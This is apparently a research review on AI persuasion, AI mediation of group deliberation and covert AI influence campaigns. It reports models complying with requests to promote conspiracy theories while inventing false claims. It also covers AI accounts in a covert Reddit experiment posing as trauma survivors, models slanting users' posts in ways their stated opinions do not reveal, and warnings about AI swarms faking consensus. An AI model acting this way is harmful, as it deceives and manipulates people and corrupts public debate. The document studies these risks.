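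If evidence is what changes people's minds, a chatbot should be less persuasive when little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested this within days of two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Almost nothing was known about the first gunman's motives. In both cases, talking to the chatbot reduced participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with a control group, around half the effect for older theories. In the conversations about the Trump shooting, the model relied less on facts and more on pointing out how little was known yet.

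Other participants read a list of the known facts instead of talking to the model. Their belief fell by only about one point more than the control group's. The conversation, in which the model could apply the facts to a person's own suspicions, reduced belief much more. The benefit may not carry over to the next event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had been through the debunking conversation were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the second attempt. But the Kirk conversations had no significant effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

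### The levers of political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, applied the method to ordinary politics on a much larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part, and most talked to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned position, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation moved people towards the model's position by 9.4 points on average, compared with a control group.

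The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions, and randomly assigned people to the different versions. This let them estimate the effect of each change.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's first stage of training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
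| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Training the model to imitate earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3, not significant |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive when the researchers post-trained them in the same way. But size made no clear difference among models that companies had post-trained with their own methods. For example, GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

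The most effective of the researchers' own training methods used a second model, called a reward model, which learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Companies' own models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

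Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point when the researchers gave some models a person's age, gender, party and stated reasons for their opinion. A profile may add little to what the model learns from the conversation, because people soon reveal their reasons as they type replies. If so, the result is compatible with the conspiracy experiments, which were designed around answering a person's own reasons.

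Most of these factors seem to work by adding checkable claims to the conversation. Instructing the model to supply information worked better than instructing it to use storytelling, appeals to moral values or deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen at length before they argue. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

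### More claims, fewer of them true

The researchers had a search-enabled version of GPT-4o check 466,769 claims from the conversations, after confirming on a sample that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. The most persuasive versions were less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. OpenAI's newer post-training, which had made GPT-4o much more persuasive, also cut the share of accurate claims by about 13 percentage points.

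When the researchers picked out the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the average effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. They therefore contained about three times as many accurate claims as usual and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

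The falsehoods may be a side effect of trying to say so much, rather than the reason people changed their minds. Versions that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. Telling one model to make information up did not make it more persuasive either, but this test was weak because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

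### Choosing a candidate

People might be harder to persuade about parties and candidates, which they often care about more than single policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They did this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

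The conversations lasted three to five rounds. Lin and colleagues report that they shifted preferences more than political advertisements usually do, and that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Voters even moved towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about a candidate's character, according to a summary from Nature Asia (2025). In all three countries, models that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for the left-wing one. In a commentary published with the paper, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that the information the models draw on is uneven, so one side's voters may hear more falsehoods even when the models are instructed to be truthful. The gap could also come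 partly from how the researchers judged accuracy, since campaign claims are hard to judge neutrally.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with skilled human persuaders. British participants talked by text to either a person or an AI, without being told which, and the person or AI argued for one of ten policy positions. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

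The human opponents were competitive debaters and professional canvassers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

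| Persuader | Shift in attitude, in points |
|---|---|
| Laypeople chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament for laypeople | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

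Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

Slowing the AI down made far more difference. The debaters wrote 54 words at a time and took about a minute and a half over each reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. If the missing claims explain the whole drop, each doubling of their number adds

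4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points.

At the levers study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, 25 fewer claims would have meant a drop of 7.5 points. Each extra claim therefore probably adds less than the one before.

The contest suited the AI in some ways. Everyone was typing to a stranger, and the researchers had disabled pasting, so debaters could not bring in prepared paragraphs. A friend, a doctor or a canvasser at the door might do better.

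The last experiment measured donations rather than stated opinions. After talking to an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a control conversation did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more than the control.

### Arguing for a falsehood

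If the number of claims matters so much, a chatbot that invents its evidence might persuade people as well as an honest one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Anyone the model had misled received a correction at the end.

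| Model and instructions | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
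| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the models could strengthen a belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as they could weaken it. The standard GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference, since it complied with 97% of requests to promote a theory. Models that invented more false claims weren't clearly more persuasive. Claude invented much less than Gemini or Grok and was at least as persuasive.

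A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, promoted the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations and usually argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that a company can build a capable model that resists being used this way, but that most companies had not. Newer models from the same companies may behave differently.

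Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it nearly two-thirds less effective at promoting a theory but barely changed how well it debunked one. In about 15% of cases the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which a fact-checker might miss by checking each sentence separately.

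Truth had some advantages even without that instruction. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation with Claude or Grok promoting it, the share rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they privately suspect, which would slow the spread of falsehoods they heard from a chatbot.

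Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief to about 6 points below its starting level. But the second conversation came immediately, and the researchers told people that the first chatbot had misled them. Someone misled outside a study would probably not be told.

### From a paid study to an election

Participants in these experiments were paid volunteers. Those in the contest with debaters talked for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would willingly give to a political campaign. The British participants in the levers study could have stopped after two exchanges without losing their fee but went on for seven on average, so people may keep talking once they have started, but getting them to start is harder. A conversation that moves people by 13 points but reaches one voter in a hundred changes average opinion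 by 0.13 points, the same as a message that moves people by 0.26 points and reaches half of voters.

People in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the effects might not carry over to a real campaign. Being forewarned could make people more resistant, or more willing to listen than they would be to an uninvited message. Chatbots that try to persuade people without telling them need to be tested separately.

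Most of the political effect fades. In the levers study, between 36% and 42% of the shift from conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to AIs, debaters and canvassers five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the effect had kept fading at the first month's rate, less than 2% of it would have remained after five months (0.42⁵ ≈ 0.013) rather than about 14%. Most of the effect therefore seems to fade early, while a small part lasts much longer. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

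In the conspiracy study, the effect did not fade over two months. This may be because people keep hearing both sides of a live political question, which pulls them back towards their old opinion, but seldom come across new evidence for an old conspiracy theory.

These studies also asked people what they thought or how they intended to vote, but none checked how anyone voted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. Their own donation experiment shows that a chatbot can change behaviour immediately, but at most £1 was at stake. When they offered the same people another bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much those people gave.

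### When true claims have the advantage

Participants could rarely tell when a persuader was making false claims. In the contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Any advantage the truth has must therefore come mainly from the speaker's side.

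Persuasion with facts favours the truth if the speaker sticks to accurate claims and the facts mostly support one conclusion. A model that may use only true statements will find many against the idea that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behaviour, and few for it. By the rough estimate above, a persuader who can find only a quarter as many usable claims has an effect about 5 points smaller. The 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues included a small test of the reverse case, because about 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control research. The model had instructions to argue against these as well, but it did not reduce belief in them. Only a couple of dozen people were involved, so the result is suggestive at most.

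On many political questions, such as whether to allow more immigration or introduce a new tax, there are true and relevant things to say on both sides, so a model that never lied could argue either side at length. An accuracy rule would make such a debate better informed, but the side with the more persuasive model, or with more people willing to talk to it, could still win.

The rule also binds only those who accept it. A company can train its chatbot to refuse to promote falsehoods, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.2. But Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B is free to download, and models of that size can run on a laptop.

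## AI as a mediator between people who disagree

An AI mediator looks for something that people on both sides can accept, unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, which argued for one side. Some systems draft a joint statement from everyone's opinions, while others reword the messages that opponents send each other.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine on groups, usually of five people, who discussed questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

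Each group member first writes a short paragraph in private, giving an opinion and usually some reasons. An LLM reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 group statements. A second, smaller model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. In the experiments, the system repeated this process to produce several statements, which the members ranked themselves. They then criticised the top-ranked statement in private, and the system used the criticisms to produce revised statements. Each question took about 15 minutes.

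Here is an invented example. Ana wants votes at 16, Ben wants to keep the age at 18, and Cal would try the change in local elections. Draft A lowers the age for all elections. Draft B lowers it for local elections only, with a review afterwards. Draft C keeps it at 18 and adds politics lessons in schools. The second model predicts these rankings:

| | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | C | B |
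| Second choice | B | B | A |
| Third choice | C | A | C |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Ben and Cal prefer B to A, and Ana and Cal prefer B to C, so B beats each of the others two to one and wins. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all of them.

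Ben might then object that trials tend to become permanent. A revised draft could say that the lower age will lapse unless Parliament renews it. Ben would still oppose votes at 16, but he may accept that statement.

When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, the simulated election did most to win people's endorsement, according to a follow-up by some of the same team, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

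### What happened in the groups

The research involved 5,734 UK residents. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and paid them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of what the group thought. The machine had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

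The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group of five split 3–2 scores 20 points and one split 4–1 scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person in every five groups switching sides to turn a 3–2 split into 4–1. In the first of three rounds of testing, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

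Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. Groups that preferred the human mediator's statement did converge, by a similar amount. Having a joint statement therefore seems to matter more than whether an AI wrote it. The lack of a common text to agree on may also explain why one-to-one policy chats in *DeliberationBench* left opinions as spread out as before.

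The researchers measured how much weight the machine gave to minority opinions by converting each text into numbers and placing it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements. The weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. But people's own opinions shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority, with the majority growing in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

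The team repeated the test with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions in three weekly online sessions. Agreement rose again, and on some questions separate groups shifted in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, for easier asylum from 39% to 51%, and for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%. Views on Brexit did not change. The shifts could mean that the model was steering people, but groups whose statements favoured a proposal more strongly were not significantly more likely to move towards it.

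These sessions left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears, and the machine does not check facts. If everyone in a group believes the same falsehood, the machine may produce a clear statement of it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the system as a tool for people who are already informed and says that informing them would take separate systems. Agreement on asylum policy therefore does not show that people know how many asylum seekers there are.

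### Sorting 50,000 replies

The British government uses an AI tool, Consult, for the simpler job of grouping replies to public consultations into themes and showing officials the results on a dashboard. In May 2025 the government announced the tool's first live use, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. According to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the tool's ranking of the most important themes was nearly identical to the ranking that followed expert review.

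The tool was less exact on individual replies. The government's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. If both shares were 0.76, about a quarter of the labels it applied were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the themes that experts saw in the replies. Such errors can largely cancel out in a ranking of common themes, but they matter more when one person raises a problem that nobody else has noticed.

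Consult later sorted more than 50,000 replies about the water industry before the government decided to abolish the regulator Ofwat. Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements* reports that this took two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Their checking time averages about 1.6 seconds per reply, so they can't have read them all. In a project described in the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), AI helped staff review replies, but people still read and checked every one, which presumably saved less time.

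The trade magazine also says that Consult matched two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Those figures can't both measure the same thing, because if Consult had matched each group on 83% of the replies, the groups would have agreed with each other on at least 66% (83 + 83 − 100). Perhaps a match with either group counted.

Consult doesn't mediate, because the people who reply to a consultation don't see a joint statement or get a chance to criticise it. They are also self-selected, and sorting their replies faster doesn't make them more representative.

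Another kind of AI moderator has led live group discussions on Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls. In a 2023 study of the platform, cited by Tessler and colleagues, participants rated these discussions as highly as those led by people.

### Rewording messages between opponents

Online political arguments might go better if people phrased things differently. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested this in October 2022 with 1,574 Americans, who chatted by text with someone they disagreed with about gun laws. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one partner three new versions of a message before they sent it. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. Senders could pick a version, edit it or keep their own words, and they accepted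 a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

People whose partners had the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect their opponents' views in general. The increase in respect was about 6 points in chats long enough for all four planned suggestions, but only 44% of participants were in such chats. The people who used the assistant also became more willing to respect opponents, but they did not enjoy the conversation more.

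Opinions on gun policy shifted slightly in all the chats, and the assistant did not affect the shift. Argyle and colleagues had hoped for this result, because they wanted to improve the tone without influencing anyone's views. They found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

Recipients felt understood, but the senders may only have clicked on a sentence that GPT-3 wrote, so the study can't show how much they understood. The senders' greater respect for their opponents suggests that sending the messages affected them too.

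Other studies suggest that tone and opinion can change separately. Wang and colleagues found that Reddit comments became more partisan but less hostile after ChatGPT's release. Argyle (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's views but had weaker and less consistent effects on their respect for opponents. In experiments with 1,035 people, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against participants' most polarized opinions. The chatbots that responded more receptively did more to warm participants' feelings towards human opponents.

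The instructions given to an AI assistant can change who talks to whom. In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 557 people discussed politics in small groups and could switch groups after every three-minute round. GPT-4o gave some of them suggestions that helped them express their own view, and gave others suggestions that also took account of what the rest of the group thought.

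Groups became more mixed with the second kind of help, as the tendency of like-minded people to end up together fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1. With the first kind, that tendency did not change significantly, but the average opinions of different groups moved further apart. People rarely changed their minds in any version (6.4% of cases), so the differences came mainly from people moving between groups.

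Participants sent 96% of the AI messages they used without changing a word. Those who relied on the AI most also sent the most messages, so its wording made up a large part of the discussion.

### A slight slant, repeated across a network

If people send an AI's wording unchanged, they also send any slant in it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine LLMs to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics without changing the writer's meaning. Software scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Every model shifted texts in a consistent direction on many topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism. When asked directly, the models gave favourable answers about atheism, so a chatbot's stated opinion is a poor guide to the slant of its edits.

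To work out what such edits might do to a whole network, the researchers adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. At each step,

a person's new opinion = λ × their original opinion + (1 − λ) × the average opinion in the posts they see.

Here λ is stubbornness, from 0 for someone who only follows others to 1 for someone who never moves. The AI edits each post before others see it. In the simplest version,

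opinion in the edited post = m × the writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν,

where ν is the position the AI pulls towards and m is close to 1 if it edits lightly.

Suppose that the average opinion starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8. The AI's first edits move the average post from 0.5 to 0.53. People read these posts, and their average opinion rises to 0.524. Their next posts reflect this new average and the AI edits them again, so the average opinion rises to 0.541, then 0.554, and settles at about 0.586. The total shift of 0.086 is almost three times the 0.03 shift from the first edits.

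If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the general result is

final shift = slant of a single edit × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)].

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.9. If λ were 0.5, the multiplier would be about 0.9, and the network would slightly weaken the slant. With edits this light, the slant grows only if λ is below about 0.47.

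Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on the follower links of about 80,000 real Twitter users, using slants they had measured in one of Google's Gemma models. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the slant of a single edit. That change can still be small if the slant is tiny.

These results come from simulations and don't show that any real person's opinion changed. In the simulations, users who adopt the AI let it edit everything they post, nobody notices the slant or reacts against it, and no news arrives from outside the network. How stubborn real people are matters most, because it determines whether a slant grows or shrinks, but the researchers had to assume values for it. Platforms can also withdraw such tools, as LinkedIn did in 2026 with the post-improvement feature the researchers use as an example.

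In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) put real people and AI in the same small network. Participants passed on and revised statements about whether red meat causes disease, aiming for something their neighbours would accept. The network in which half the participants were Grok ended up less polarized than the all-human one, partly because the statements denying the link disappeared. That fits a model in which AI brings people together by drawing them towards one side. But the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so chance could explain the difference.

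A company can also introduce a slant through the instructions it gives its chatbot. When Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature on 78 old posts about abortion, Grok backed up anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer significant when they removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives".

### Vague statements, lost contact and no authority

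A system trained to maximise endorsement may produce statements with very little content, because people who disagree can both endorse them. Tessler and colleagues accept that this could happen in large groups. They point out that the statements were informative in small groups, which the outside raters' judgements support, and that a statement can also record where a group agrees and where it disagrees.

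For larger groups, they suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then merging the statements ten at a time. People could check the result at every level. But a view held by 5% of people would be missing from about 60% of the tables (0.95¹⁰), and at most of the remaining tables one person would have to defend it alone. The process might therefore produce a clear statement by dropping objections that would have complicated it.

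Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to reach consensus. The machine's creators reply that people may endorse a statement because the process was fair, even though they still disagree.

Participants also never speak to each other, so they have little chance to build trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life. Tessler and colleagues concede that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other. But they also note that privacy lets people say what they really think, and that participants often reported learning about other views. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write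 and come back as the discussion develops, so AI mediation removes the contact that normally comes with a discussion without saving much of the effort.

AI can also prepare people for a conversation without taking part in it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, then joined a three-person discussion without AI. Across 391 groups, discussion quality was 0.31 SD higher in the chatbot groups than in groups whose members had watched an unrelated video, and 0.27 SD higher than in groups whose members had answered similar questions in writing. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for those who disagreed with them. The same AI model asked the questions and scored the discussions,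 so the scores might have favoured its own style of reasoning, although they agreed well with those of another model and human raters.

Finally, a group statement is not binding. Tessler and colleagues say the machine's output is only a proposal for people to accept or reject. They praise the 20-year public consultation that changed how the United States allocates donated kidneys. An AI mediator could have shortened the drafting, but the new rules mattered because the transplant system used them. A council or neighbourhood association could give a statement similar force by promising in advance to vote on it.

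Some people might avoid discussions mediated by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology.

Others might misstate their views to get a result they prefer. In the voting-age example, Ana's favourite draft loses to the compromise. If she wrote as though she would rather keep the age at 18 than run a local trial, the model would rank C above B for her. Then B would beat A, A would beat C and C would beat B, each by two to one. This three-way tie would give her favourite a chance of winning, but she would risk ending up with the draft she likes least. Participants in the experiments had little reason to try this, because no policy depended on what they wrote.

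## Covert and large-scale persuasion with AI

Participants in the persuasion and mediation experiments had all agreed to take part in a study, whereas covert influence campaigns target people without their consent and hide who is behind the message. Such campaigns existed long before LLMs. Around the 2016 American election, staff at the Internet Research Agency, a state-backed Russian organisation, posed as ordinary Americans on Twitter.

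### What AI changes

An LLM can write a campaign's thousandth message at almost no cost, whereas a campaign that relies on people needs staff time for each one. The model can also write in languages that nobody on the campaign speaks, though it writes some better than others. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, suggests that a lack of training text in some languages may limit campaigns that run without human help.

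AI accounts can also reply to people. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive than single messages, so accounts that reply could persuade more people than accounts that only post, if people talk to them.

Finally, AI changes how fake accounts coordinate. Older networks could often be spotted because their accounts posted the same words at the same time. AI accounts can push the same idea in different words, at different hours and in the style of each community.

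### The warning about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of campaigns that combine all these abilities. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The 22 researchers include David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, who ran the experiments on conspiracy beliefs.

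Their main concern is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a crowd's judgement is useful only if its members think independently. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If one operator runs all 101 accounts, readers can learn from the majority view only what the operator wants them to think.

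Schroeder and colleagues also predict that swarms could harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life. They think swarms could erode confidence in courts and election authorities so much that voters would accept a postponed election.

The researchers say these forecasts depend on how platforms and governments act. Their evidence covers separate parts of the threat. People have rated falsehoods written by LLMs as more human-like than those written by humans, models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in experiments, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. None of this shows a swarm with all the features in their definition. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still described swarms as a plausible near-future development.

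Schroeder and colleagues use the Russian campaign of 2016 as their example of what came before AI, and attribute some of its limits to its reliance on human labour, which AI could remove. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the campaign's posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Producing more posts won't help much if they keep reaching the same 1% of users.

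### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on Reddit users without telling them. They chose Change My View, a forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and publicly mark the replies that change their mind. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. More than a dozen accounts posted over 1,700 AI-written comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

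The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. Even so, the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The instructions to the models falsely stated that the forum's users had given informed consent, iAfrica reports.

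In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judging by how often people marked their view as changed. They also wrote that no user had raised concerns about AI. This shows that the accounts could go unchallenged for months in a well-moderated forum, though some readers may have been suspicious without saying so.

The persuasion figure is harder to interpret. People post on Change My View because they want to hear counterarguments, so the accounts did not have to win their attention. A false story about surviving an assault may also persuade people whom the argument alone would not. If the human comments used for comparison included hasty one-line replies, beating them would be much easier than beating a good debater.

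The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. They called it psychological manipulation and complained to the university. The forum's members had not consented, and its rules banned undisclosed AI. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Dataconomy. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its ethics approval but gave the lead researcher a warning.

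The researchers argued that telling users would have spoiled the test. After the outcry they decided not to publish, so the claim of a three- to sixfold advantage rests on a withdrawn draft.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A later field experiment had a control group and produced a much smaller estimate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

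Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

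The covert chatbot could argue its case only when users brought up economic policy, which most people probably don't do very often. The small effect may therefore reflect a lack of opportunities more than weak covert arguments. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect presumably had little time to fade.

The estimate of 0.034 SD is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be about ±0.085 SD before any adjustment for people's earlier opinions. The true effect could then be zero, or more than three times the estimate. Even the upper end would be a third of the effect of the open conversation.

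This experiment tested a chatbot that people chose to consult, which differs from a fake account that appears in a feed unrequested. A fake account can raise any subject, but people can scroll past it.

### Campaigns that investigators have caught

Before the 2024 presidential election, American intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign influence operations that were experimenting with AI, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI also began publishing reports on operations from Russia, China, Iran and elsewhere that had used ChatGPT.

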